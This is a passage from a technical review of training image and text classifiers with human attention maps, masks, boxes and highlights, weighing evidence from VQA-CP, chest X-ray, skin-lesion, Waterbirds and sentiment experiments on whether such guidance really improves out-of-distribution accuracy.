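On the VQA-CP test, every version beat the baseline by about eight or nine points, but the choice of scores changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The differences among the versions of either method were not statistically significant (all p-values were at least 0.3). The versions also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. HINT with human scores and HINT with random scores were both right or both wrong on about 91% of them, compared with 83.6% for HINT with human scores and the unguided baseline.

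The other columns show that every version lost accuracy on its own training questions and on VQA v2, where the priors do not change. Shrestha and colleagues therefore conclude that the extra loss acts as regularisation. It makes the model fit the training data less closely, so the model defaults less often to the most frequent answer. This raises accuracy on VQA-CP, where that answer is often wrong, and lowers it elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a small gain on VQA v2, but they had applied the ordinary task loss to all the training questions during fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues reproduced the gain when they did the same, but accuracy on VQA v2 fell steadily when they fine-tuned only on the questions with human maps, as they had on VQA-CP.

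The breakdown by type of question supports their account. HINT with human scores raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% on yes/no questions, from 12.0% to 13.8% on counting questions, and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all others. Whatever the mix of questions, at least 6.3 of the 8.1 points must therefore have come from yes/no questions, where the model starts out below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Suppose "no" is correct for 70% of such questions in training and 30% in the test. A model that always answers "no" would score 70% in training and 30% in the test. If it guessed at random instead, it would score 50% on both, gaining 20 points on the test without using the image. Random guessing wouldn't reach 65%, though. Some models may have had useful information from the image that their preference for "no" had overridden, or they may have shifted towards answering "yes". The experiment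 doesn't separate these possibilities.

To show that neither maps nor gradients are necessary, Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned UpDn with an extra term that treats every possible answer as wrong:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which scores each possible answer separately as right or wrong, and $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities. Applying the term to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave 48.9% on the VQA-CP test, and applying it to all of them gave 48.2%. The term lowers each answer's raw score in proportion to its current probability, so it has the largest effect on the answers the model favours most, such as "no". But with $\lambda = 1$, the combined loss is lowest when every probability is half what it would be without the term, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The gain therefore probably arises before training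 reaches that minimum. Shrestha and colleagues report the result after eight passes over the data.

They also measured how often a correct answer was properly grounded, meaning the box with the largest gradient was among the three that people found most relevant. With human scores, 29.76% of correct answers were properly grounded for HINT and 19.78% for SCR. Both figures were higher than those for the other versions of the same method, so the human maps did change the attributions in the intended direction, but this change did not explain the methods' accuracy.

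The human maps may have done a little more than this on questions in the "other" category, which has the widest range of answers. SCR got 48.0% on these questions with human scores and 45.1% with random scores. On yes/no questions, it got 70.3% with human scores and 74.7% with random scores, and the two differences cancel out in the overall accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues tested significance only for overall accuracy, so it's unclear how reliable the 2.9-point gain on "other" questions is.

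Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, also argue that the detector's features for a box often don't represent what the box contains. If the features for a box around a banana don't represent the banana, training a model to rely on that box can't teach it to recognise bananas, and a human map has little advantage over a random one. They report that grounding methods can be much more effective once the evaluation corrects for this. The 2019 gains still can't be credited to the human maps, because random maps reproduced them on the same features that HINT and SCR used, but the failure may not extend to better image features.

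### A conjecture about gradients

In a research roundup on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on AI safety, Quintin first guessed that random maps help because models benefit from depending on few of their inputs, no matter which ones. He later edited the post to suggest instead that random maps shrink the model's gradients with respect to its inputs, which makes its behaviour smoother. He presents this as his best guess and did not test it.

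HINT's loss gives the idea some support. If the random scores change on every pass, there is no ranking to learn, and any pair of boxes is in the wrong order half of the time. The average explanation loss is then

$$\frac12\sum_{r<r'}|\alpha_r - \alpha_{r'}|$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of boxes. Training can lower it by making all the gradients smaller or more alike, and in no other way.

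There are also reasons for doubt. The term that treats every answer as wrong produced the same gain without explicitly penalising gradients, although it may shrink them indirectly by making the model less confident. HINT's gradients are also with respect to the image, while the shortcut is in the question, so a model that responds less to the image would, if anything, have to rely more on the question. Measuring the gradients before and after fine-tuning would help settle this, but Shrestha and colleagues do not report their size.

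### VisFIS and its four objectives

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and looked for a form of supervision that would pass the control. VisFIS (Visual Feature Importance Supervision) adds four objectives to the usual task loss. Let the irrelevance mask $m$ be 1 on the boxes that people consider unimportant and 0 on the rest. The altered input $x_{\text{rel}}$ keeps only the relevant boxes and $x_{\text{irr}}$ only the irrelevant ones, with a vector of −1s in place of each missing box. $E$ is the human importance map, $A$ is the model's attribution and $\hat A$ is the same attribution rescaled to length 1.

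Sufficiency: the model should give the right answer from the relevant boxes alone.

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \text{CrossEntropy}(f(x_{\text{rel}}),\, y)$$

Uncertainty means that the model should spread its probability evenly over all answers when given only the irrelevant boxes. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $U$ is the uniform distribution.

$$L_{\text{unc}} = \text{KL}(U,\, f(x_{\text{irr}}))$$

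Invariance: irrelevant boxes should have no attribution.

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_i m_i\,|\hat A_i|$$

Alignment: the attribution should point in the same direction as the human map. The minus sign is there because training minimises the loss.

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{A\cdot E}{\|A\|\,\|E\|}$$

The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives change the input, while invariance and alignment constrain the attribution. Invariance is closely related to the 2017 gradient penalty, but both invariance and alignment ignore the attribution's overall size, so uniform smoothing can't satisfy either. Ying and colleagues computed attributions with input gradients, methods based on removing boxes, and a version of SHAP they had made differentiable. Input gradients gave the best accuracy when all the objectives were combined, although other methods were more faithful in their tests.

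They used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, the kind of data Shrestha and colleagues had called for. GQA has real photographs and questions generated from descriptions of the scene. VQA-HAT has the same kind of human sharpening maps that HINT used. Instead of using VQA-CP, they made their own splits by a similar procedure. They grouped questions by their first few words and put 80% of each group in either the training pool or the out-of-distribution test, and the remaining 20% in the other. They chose settings using held-out data that resembled the training set.

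Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy in distribution, then out of distribution. "Random deletions" is a baseline that trains on copies of the input with randomly chosen boxes removed and uses no human maps. LXMERT is a larger network pretrained on images and text. The VQA-HAT figures leave out yes/no and counting questions.

| Data and model | Labels only | Random deletions | VisFIS | VisFIS with random maps |
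|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, UpDn | 71.4 / 36.8 | 71.7 / 39.1 | 72.8 / 43.8 | 69.7 / 33.3 |
| GQA, UpDn | 51.8 / 31.8 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 49.8 / 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT, UpDn | 37.5 / 28.8 | 38.0 / 29.3 | 38.8 / 31.2 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| CLEVR-XAI, LXMERT | 86.9 / 73.8 | 86.5 / 73.5 | 87.4 / 74.8 | 85.8 / 71.8 |

VisFIS improved accuracy both in and out of distribution, which HINT and SCR had not done in tests by Shrestha and colleagues. The gain disappeared with random maps. HINT and SCR did not significantly improve on the better unsupervised baseline on any of these datasets, even when Ying and colleagues included the yes/no questions of VQA-HAT. So the large gains of 2019 didn't carry over to other splits with changed priors.

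The gains from VisFIS are smaller than they appear in the first row. On CLEVR-XAI, UpDn gained 7.0 points out of distribution, 2.3 of which came from random deletions alone. When Ying and colleagues re-split the same dataset at random three times, the gains over labels alone were between 2.4 and 3.4 points. For LXMERT, the gain was about one point.

With random maps, accuracy fell below that of labels alone in every row, probably because the sufficiency objective often trained the model to answer without the relevant object. The 10.5-point gap between human and random maps on CLEVR-XAI therefore overstates what the human maps contributed. Their 4.7-point gain over random deletions is a fairer estimate for that split.

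Ying and colleagues also gave random maps to one objective at a time and kept human maps for the other three. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random sufficiency maps, 39.6% with random alignment maps and 41.9% with random uncertainty maps. Invariance, the objective most like the original gradient penalty, did just as well with random maps, at 44.2%. Used alone with human maps, invariance had raised accuracy from 36.8% to 38.9%, less than alignment (41.6%) or sufficiency (40.9%).

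### Plausible attributions and correct answers

VisFIS found only a weak link between a model's accuracy and how closely its attributions match the human maps, although Selvaraju and colleagues had assumed that a model improves because its attributions become more like those maps. Ying and colleagues measured this match, or plausibility, as a rank correlation, using an attribution method that keeps one box at a time and removes the others. On CLEVR-XAI, plausibility was 0.29 for the model trained only on labels and 0.23 for the full VisFIS model, which was more accurate. The alignment objective alone gave the most plausible attributions, at 0.37, but lower accuracy than VisFIS. Across all their UpDn models on this dataset, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, which could not be distinguished from zero.

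About four million individual predictions were sorted by the faithfulness of their attributions, which was tested both by removing the boxes with the highest attribution and by keeping only those boxes. When the attribution was faithful, the answer was correct about 90% of the time if the attribution matched the human map as closely as possible, and about 12.5% of the time if it matched least. When the attribution was unfaithful, its plausibility (how closely it matched the human map) had almost no relation to correctness.

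This makes sense, because whether the boxes with high attribution contain the right object matters only if the model depends on those boxes. But the result is a correlation across predictions, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, and doesn't show that training for plausibility improves accuracy. In practice, a heatmap on the right object is a reason to trust an answer only after someone has checked that the heatmap is faithful.

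They then asked whether in-distribution tests of what a model relies on could predict its out-of-distribution accuracy. For each model they measured how accurate it was with only the relevant boxes, how much its answers changed when irrelevant boxes were added or removed, and how confident it was with only irrelevant boxes. VisFIS scored much better than the unguided model on all three measures. In-distribution accuracy alone correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy at 0.863. Adding the three measures gave 0.852, so they did not improve the prediction. Passing such tests is therefore no substitute for testing on data in which the shortcut fails.

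### Two models with the same grounding losses

In a more recent use of grounding supervision, *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) sets out to produce two models whose reasoning is already known, to check whether attribution methods can tell them apart. The images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one dataset there are no red squares anywhere else, so counting all of them always gives the right answer. In the other, there are extra red squares elsewhere in the grid, so this shortcut works only 36% of the time.

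They trained an MDETR network on each dataset in two phases. The first phase penalises the model when the boxes it draws for the phrases in a question differ from the reference boxes, and the second trains it to answer. The model trained on the shortcut dataset scored 100% on its own kind of data but 49% on the other kind. It still scored 100% on questions that ask only whether a coloured shape is present or how many there are, but on sparse grids it correctly answered 8% of the counting questions with two spatial conditions. The other model scored at least 98% on every type of question.

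Supervision with boxes therefore did not prevent the shortcut, probably because a box around each red square is correct whether or not the model takes account of "left of". Only the extra red squares in the second dataset distinguish a model that uses "left of" from one that ignores it. Belsare and colleagues describe the architecture and losses as identical for both models, but their appendix mentions modulating the grounding loss, so the data may not have been the only difference.

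The attribution methods mostly failed to distinguish the two models. MultiViz placed about 44% of its total attribution in the marked regions for both models. MultiSHAP placed 69% there for the shortcut model and 62% for the model that had learned the spatial relation. This may be partly because both models use the red squares, and a heatmap over objects can't show whether a model also checked their positions.

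## Masks and bounding boxes on medical and natural images

In chest X-rays, skin photographs and pictures of birds, the misleading cue is in the image itself, rather than in the wording of a question as in visual question answering, so a mask should be more likely to help. The results of two experiments on such images seem to conflict. Masks on chest X-rays sometimes improved accuracy after a correlation had changed, but models with better-placed heatmaps were not reliably more accurate. Bounding boxes on about 1% of the images in a bird dataset improved accuracy on birds in unfamiliar surroundings, and example heatmaps moved onto the bird.

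### Chest X-rays with a reversed correlation

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that the heatmaps of a model that generalises well highlight the right anatomy. They built three datasets in which a cue is associated with one class in training and the other class in validation and test data.

The first dataset is synthetic. Each of its 500 training images contains one or two crosses, and the network has to tell how many. A small box sits in the bottom left corner of images with one cross and in the bottom right corner of images with two. The test images have the corners swapped, so a network that relies on the box gets an AUC of 0.

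The second combines chest X-rays from the NIH and the PadChest collection, and the label is whether the patient has an enlarged heart. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with the condition come from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. In the test images, these proportions are reversed. Classes and hospitals are balanced, so a rule that ranks images only by their source would have an AUC of 0.90 in training and 0.10 in the test. A circular mask marks the edges of the image as irrelevant, because the average images from the two sources differ there.

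The third dataset uses pneumonia X-rays from a Radiological Society of North America competition. The beam passes through the chest from front to back in some images and from back to front in others. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia images show one view, and in the test set 90% show the other. The relevant region is the area inside the boxes that experts drew around signs of pneumonia. Viviano and colleagues also made a version of both real datasets without the correlation.

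They compared five ways of using the masks, all with the same 18-layer network. Two penalise gradients outside the relevant region: the 2017 penalty and GradMask, which Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, had introduced for medical images. With $m$ equal to 1 outside the region, and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_0$ as the outputs for "diseased" and "healthy", GradMask adds the term

$$\lambda\left\| m\odot\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\right\|_2$$

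The penalty applies only to the gap between the two outputs, so a pixel that raises both equally is not penalised. In the original test, with 64 to 128 training images per task, mean AUC rose on three tasks (from 0.809 to 0.836 for the liver, for example) and fell on the fourth, brain tumours, from 0.826 to 0.798. None of these tasks tested the model on data where a correlation differed from the training set.

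The other three methods use no attribution. They make a copy $\tilde x$ of each image $x$ and shuffle the copy's pixels outside the relevant region. ActDiff (activation difference) adds $\lambda\,\|h(\tilde x)-h(x)\|_2$ to the loss, where $h$ is the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the copies from the originals by those numbers, and trains the first network to make the two indistinguishable. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies and tests on ordinary images.

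Viviano and colleagues scored each heatmap by keeping as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the relevant region contains, then dividing the overlap of the two areas by their union. The scores depend on the size of the region. Randomly placed attribution would get about 0.33 if the region covers half of the image and about 0.05 if it covers a tenth. The table gives averages over ten runs, with overlap measured on input gradients.

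| Method | Hospital reversed: AUC | Hospital reversed: overlap | View reversed: AUC | View reversed: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

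On the synthetic images, overlap and AUC rose together. The network trained on labels had an AUC of 0, and all the methods did better, although training with the two gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best scores. Oddly, networks trained only on shuffled copies solved the task while their heatmaps still highlighted the box. Their training images contained no intact box, so they may have responded to it as an unfamiliar shape. If that response was the same whichever corner the box was in, it would shift every score equally and leave the AUC unchanged.

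Across the individual runs on real X-rays, Viviano and colleagues found no positive relation between AUC and overlap. With the hospitals reversed, shuffled copies gave the best AUC but left the overlap slightly below that of ordinary training (the AUC also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09). ActDiff gave a much higher overlap but raised the AUC by only 0.03. With the views reversed, GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC of 0.49. A network that ignores the image scores 0.5, so GradMask may have removed the view cue without teaching the network anything about pneumonia. ActDiff had an AUC of 0.68, but its overlap fell. The overlap also fell when they measured it with occlusion or with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one.

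The largest of these gains may have little to do with the masks. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the search for ActDiff's settings, allowing much smaller values of $\lambda$. On the reversed views the best value was about $9\times10^{-13}$, and the AUC was 0.71. They suspect that even a tiny weight regularises strongly when the relevant region is small. But a penalty multiplied by a trillionth should be negligible next to the classification loss, so something else probably produced the gain. It may have been the learning rate, which was nearly 600 times lower than the one for ordinary training. That would help explain why the heatmaps did not move towards the lungs.

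The poor scores of the 2017 penalty are also hard to interpret. The search covered values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 10 and selected the lowest on both reversed datasets, whereas Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. The two scales may not be comparable, because the images and networks differ, but the penalty probably had almost no effect on training.

### Coloured patches in skin photographs

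The photographs of skin lesions collected by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) contain an unintended shortcut. About half of the pictures of benign lesions show a coloured patch, and none of the pictures of malignant ones do. A network trained on labels learns to use the patch to classify lesions as benign.

*Interpretations are useful* tests a remedy called contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), the method that did better than the gradient penalty on the coloured digits. Contextual decomposition takes a group of pixels $S$, such as the patch, and splits the network's output scores into two parts:

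$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x)$$

Here $\beta_S$ is the contribution of the group and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. The method splits the values at each layer in turn until it reaches the output. CDEP then penalises the distance between the group's contribution and the contribution $e_{i,S}$ that a person considers right:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_S\big\|\beta_S(x_i) - e_{i,S}\big\|_1$$

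For the patches, $e_{i,S}$ is zero. Because $\beta_S$ measures a contribution rather than a slope, CDEP should detect the patch's effect even if the response curve is flat at the training images, where a gradient penalty would miss it. CDEP also avoids the second derivatives that a gradient penalty needs to differentiate the gradient during training, and which take up a lot of memory. With CDEP, one can freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last ones, as in the skin experiment.

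The masks came from a program that divided each photograph into areas of similar colour and picked out those far from a typical light skin tone. On test images without patches, average AUC over three runs was 0.87 for ordinary training, 0.88 for training without any patch images, and 0.89 for CDEP. The F1 score, which combines the share of malignant lesions that the network found with the share of its malignant predictions that were correct, was 0.56, 0.59 and 0.61 respectively. These differences are small but larger than the variation between runs. The 2017 penalty reduced AUC to 0.75, but this is weak evidence against it because its memory use required small batches and a low learning rate and prevented a wide search over settings.

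Discarding the images with patches thus gave about half of the benefit without an explanation loss. This was practical here because there were many benign images (19,372, compared with 2,282 malignant ones).

The most dangerous error would be to classify a malignant lesion next to a patch as harmless, but the test cannot detect it because the collection contains no such images. On images without patches, a network that had learned the patch rule still had to rely on the lesion, and it did almost as well as a network trained only on images without patches. This left little room for improvement, which may also be why accuracy did not change when Friedrich and colleagues penalised Grad-CAM activation on such patches.

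CDEP did not remove a second shortcut. Doctors often lay a ruler beside a lesion they believe to be cancerous, and in a rough count, rulers appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. The networks used the rulers with or without CDEP because the masks covered only the patches.

### Bounding boxes and the energy loss

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, worked with everyday photographs and with bounding boxes, which take much less time to draw than outlines. A box around a cat also contains some carpet, so a loss that rewards attribution everywhere in the box rewards attribution on the carpet too. Their energy loss avoids this:

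$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\,\frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)\,A_i^{+}}{\sum_i A_i^{+}}$$

The mask $m$ is 0 inside the box and 1 outside it, and $A_i^+$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ for a class that is present, with negative values set to zero. The loss is the negative of the share of positive attribution inside the box. Suppose the positive attributions add up to 6 on the cat, 2 on the carpet within the box and 2 on the wall outside. The loss is −0.8, and moving attribution from the wall to either the cat or the carpet lowers it equally. Because the loss is a ratio, uniform smoothing can't minimise it.

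Rao and colleagues compared the energy loss with three losses from earlier work. One of these, the $L_1$ loss, is the average difference between the heatmap, scaled to a maximum of 1, and a map that is 1 throughout the box and 0 elsewhere, so it favours heatmaps that fill the box evenly. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, the heatmaps from the energy loss hardly changed, while those from the $L_1$ loss got much worse.

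The energy loss is also incomplete because it ignores negative attribution. In a network with one output per class, a land background could help the network classify a landbird picture correctly by lowering its "waterbird" score, and this would not add to the loss.

Rao and colleagues also varied the attribution method and the layer at which they applied it. They guided an ordinary ResNet-50 through input times gradient and a modified version through integrated gradients. The third network was a B-cos model, designed so that its output for any image is an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. At the last layer, guidance improved the heatmaps of all three, and Grad-CAM gave nearly the same results as the other methods. The networks differed more at the input layer. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs that can contain several kinds of object, the best B-cos result had 71.7% of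 the positive attribution inside the boxes at an F1 of 79.4%, while the ordinary network reached 55.8% at an F1 of 69.0%. Rao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of ordinary networks at this layer to noise in their heatmaps.

Using boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs) raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images did about as well as boxes on all of them.

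On VOC, these heatmap gains usually came with lower F1 scores, though some guided networks improved on both measures, gaining up to 1.4 points of F1. The test photographs resemble the training photographs, so a person in the picture is still useful evidence for a bicycle, but guidance discourages the network from using it.

### Birds on the wrong background

Rao and colleagues also tested guidance on Waterbirds-100, a synthetic dataset in which the background is misleading. Every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, but in the test set each type is equally likely to appear on either background. They again used bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images. The table shows percentage accuracy for the energy loss, averaged over four runs (two for the unguided networks).

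| Network and guided layer | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unguided | 39.6 | 53.7 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, input layer | 42.4 | 47.9 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, last layer | 56.1 | 60.7 | 78.1 |
| B-cos, unguided | 37.2 | 43.4 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, input layer | 40.4 | 56.1 | 71.2 |
| B-cos, last layer | 41.0 | 53.1 | 71.1 |

In their main results, Rao and colleagues report that the B-cos network's accuracy rose by 12.7 points on waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group. But the network was less accurate on landbirds on water both before and after guidance, and gained only 3.2 points there. If the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy, as is usual, the ordinary network guided at its last layer had the better result. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, although the runs varied considerably (the standard deviation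 was 7.0 points). The background still strongly influenced this network's answers, since its accuracy was at least 97% on birds in their usual surroundings but remained close to the 50% expected from guessing on landbirds on water.

There was no run with randomly placed boxes, but another experiment does much of the same work. Rao and colleagues also trained networks to name the background instead of the bird, with the mask inverted so that the region outside the box counted as relevant. In the training set "waterbird" and "water" apply to exactly the same images. The two tasks therefore have the same labels, and only the mask distinguishes them. For a B-cos network guided at the input layer, this is how often it gave pictures of waterbirds on land the label that fits the bird:

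- guided towards the bird: 56.1%
- unguided: 43.4%
- guided towards the background: 37.2%

For landbirds on water, the corresponding figures are 40.4%, 37.2% and 29.8%. The position of the boxes mattered, because a general side effect of the extra loss would not explain why the two guided networks moved in opposite directions. The human attention maps of HINT and SCR failed this check.

### Why the results differ

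Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Viviano and colleagues also found that some methods raised AUC after the reversal. Their negative result is that the overlap between heatmap and mask did not predict which methods did so. Rao and colleagues measured a similar overlap on VOC, where it rose steeply without a matching rise in F1. For Waterbirds, they show example heatmaps without reporting a correlation with accuracy. The bird results are good evidence that guidance with boxes works, but not that heatmaps show whether it has worked.

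The gains in accuracy still look more dependable on the bird images. The most natural explanation is that bird and background occupy different parts of the picture, so the boxes exclude most of the misleading background. In X-rays, Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital almost everywhere in the image, and a change of view alters the appearance of the lungs themselves. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a misleading cue inside the relevant region. They add that a network may learn a filter inside the region and then respond to similar patterns outside it.

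Neither group varied this separation while holding everything else fixed. The closest test is the pair of digit experiments in *Interpretations are useful*. When the shortcut was a grey patch in the corner, the 2017 penalty raised accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0% and CDEP raised it to 97.2%. When the shortcut was the digit's colour, the 2017 penalty did not help and CDEP helped only partly. Both experiments used the same type of network, so separation probably explains much of the difference. Some of it may arise because the patch was marked exactly, while the colour penalty applied to randomly sampled pixels.

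The choice of guided attribution may matter as much, and only Rao and colleagues tested it under a changed correlation. For the ordinary network, guidance at the input layer added 0.4 points to overall accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered accuracy on images of waterbirds on land. Guidance at the last layer added 7.3 points overall. GradMask and the 2017 penalty both constrain gradients at the input of an ordinary network, so the X-ray experiments used the kind of guidance that helped least on Waterbirds. It is an open question whether Grad-CAM guidance would have done better on the reversed X-rays.

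Tuning cannot explain the better results on birds, because the X-ray experiments had easier conditions for it. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings, and the point at which to stop training, on validation images with the correlation reversed. They then tested how much this helped by giving the validation images the same skew as the training images and fixing $\lambda$ at 1. On the reversed views, ActDiff dropped from 0.68 to 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training, and no method reached 0.5. On the reversed hospitals, shuffled copies (0.78) and GradMask (0.74) still clearly beat ordinary training (0.64). Rao and colleagues had removed the unfamiliar combinations of bird and background from their validation set so that it would reveal nothing about the test. Their gains are therefore closer to what someone could expect if they knew of a shortcut but had no data in which it fails. Viviano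 and colleagues recommend collecting validation data from a different environment, even if nobody knows exactly how it differs.

Both groups compared tests with and without a shift. When Viviano and colleagues removed the correlation from the X-rays, no method improved AUC by more than 0.01 and several reduced it. Training on shuffled copies lowered the AUC for pneumonia detection from 0.76 to 0.50, probably because the networks had not been trained on intact images. GradMask still improved the overlap on the hospital data, from 0.48 to 0.55.

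That limits what newer medical studies can establish when they test on images from the same source as the training data. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) guided four networks on a collection of 15,000 chest X-rays with expert boxes for 14 abnormalities. Because a patient can have several abnormalities, they computed a separate Grad-CAM heatmap for each one and compared it only with that abnormality's boxes. Their loss, which is closely related to the energy loss, is the share of strong attribution that falls outside the boxes. The share of all attribution inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625 for a convolutional network, and from 0.05–0.10 to 0.40–0.57 for three transformers. Classification performance changed much less, and the change depended on the network. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), heatmaps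 also moved closer to expert annotations while validation accuracy stayed about the same.

Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration once and tested on images from the same collection, so a shortcut tied to the source of the images would still have worked in the test. They also measured alignment on Grad-CAM heatmaps, the same kind that their loss had corrected during training. They caution that better alignment is not direct evidence that the networks depend on the marked regions.

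## Sentiment classifiers that match human highlights only where they are measured

Researchers who trained text classifiers on highlighted words, an idea that dates back to work on film reviews in 2007, also often checked them only with the attribution method that had been guided in training. They found that accuracy improved on texts from new sources. The usual interpretation was that the models relied more on the highlighted words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this using attribution methods that had not been used in training. They found a small gain in accuracy but almost no sign that the models relied more on the highlighted words.

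### Reported gains on new data

Much of the case for highlights came from *ER-TEST*, by Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022). They trained BigBird, a language model that can process long texts, on highlighted sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They then tested it on new SST sentences and, without further training, on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and full-length film reviews (the Movies dataset).

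The table gives percentage accuracy over three runs, with the standard deviation, for two guided attribution methods. For both methods, the explanation loss was the average absolute difference between attributions and highlights.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 |
| Guided input times gradient | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 |
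| Guided attention | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 |

Accuracy on SST hardly changed, while accuracy on Movies rose by about six points. That rise is smaller than the standard deviation of the unguided runs, so one bad run out of three could account for much of it. Joshi and colleagues describe many of their gains as significant, but applying the test they name to their reported means and spreads gives a p-value above 0.1 for both gains on Movies. These are also two of the better versions of the 18 they tried, and one of the others scored 74.7% on Movies.

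The stronger result comes from film reviews that people had edited to reverse the verdict. With guided input times gradient, the model classified both the original and the edited version correctly for 81.5% of reviews, up from 73.9%. The edits change the relevant words and little else, so this is some evidence that the guided model responds better to those words.

Other results make it doubtful that the details of the highlights mattered. Marking every word on a general list of sentiment words worked about as well as highlights for the individual sentences (95.8% on Movies). With highlights on a random 5%, 15% and 50% of the training sentences, accuracy on Movies was 92.4%, 86.2% and 89.8%, which looks more like noise than a response to extra information. Joshi and colleagues also estimate that half an hour of highlighting helps about as much as 24 hours of labelling new sentences. At their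 annotators' speed, that means 16 highlighted sentences helped as much as 615 newly labelled ones, and 16 sentences seem too few to teach the model which words matter.

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, provide more careful evidence from a different task. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. A common shortcut is to guess from the hypothesis alone. The training data include a human-written explanation for each label. For a premise about a dog swimming and a hypothesis about a dog sleeping in his bed, the explanation was that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, which marks the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims".

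Stacey and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i}(a_{hi} - d_i)^2$$

Each layer of BERT computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, called heads. $H$ is the number of guided heads, and $a_{hi}$ is the weight that head $h$ in the last layer gives to word $i$. The target $d_i$ is zero for unmarked words and splits the attention equally among the marked ones. Guiding the three most responsive heads worked better than guiding all of them.

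Over 25 runs, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on SNLI, the usual test set, and from 79.4% to 80.2% on a subset where the hypothesis alone misleads. It rose by 0.8 and 0.9 points on the two MNLI test sets, which come from other sources. On HANS, whose sentence pairs defeat simple rules about word order and overlap, it rose from 56.8% to 58.4%, but this gain was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. On ANLI, written to be especially hard for models, accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

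As a control, they shuffled the target weights within each sentence. Accuracy then fell to 89.5% on SNLI and 78.8% on the hard subset, slightly below training on labels alone. So the content of the explanations mattered here, though the gain over labels alone was less than one point on most tests.

### Attribution from one layer and from the whole network

BERT and BigBird are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called a vector, for every word and update these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention adds a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions to each word's vector. The text begins with a summary token, and the classifier uses only that token's vector after the last layer.

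Top-layer attention is the set of weights the summary token places on the other positions in the last layer. Ferreira and colleagues call this a local attribution because it describes a single layer. Its weakness is that by the last layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words.

Suppose a two-layer model reads "a moving French drama". People highlighted "moving", but in the training data most reviews of French films happen to be positive. In the first layer, the position of "moving" gives a weight of 0.9 to "French" and 0.1 to itself, while the summary token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the summary token attends only to the position of "moving". Top-layer attention is then 1 for "moving" and 0 for "French", even though much of the information at the position of "moving" came from "French".

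A global attribution takes all the layers into account. Attention rollout does this by multiplying their attention matrices:

$$R = \tilde A^{L}\cdots\tilde A^{2}\tilde A^{1}, \qquad \tilde A^{l} = \tfrac12 A^{l} + \tfrac12 I$$

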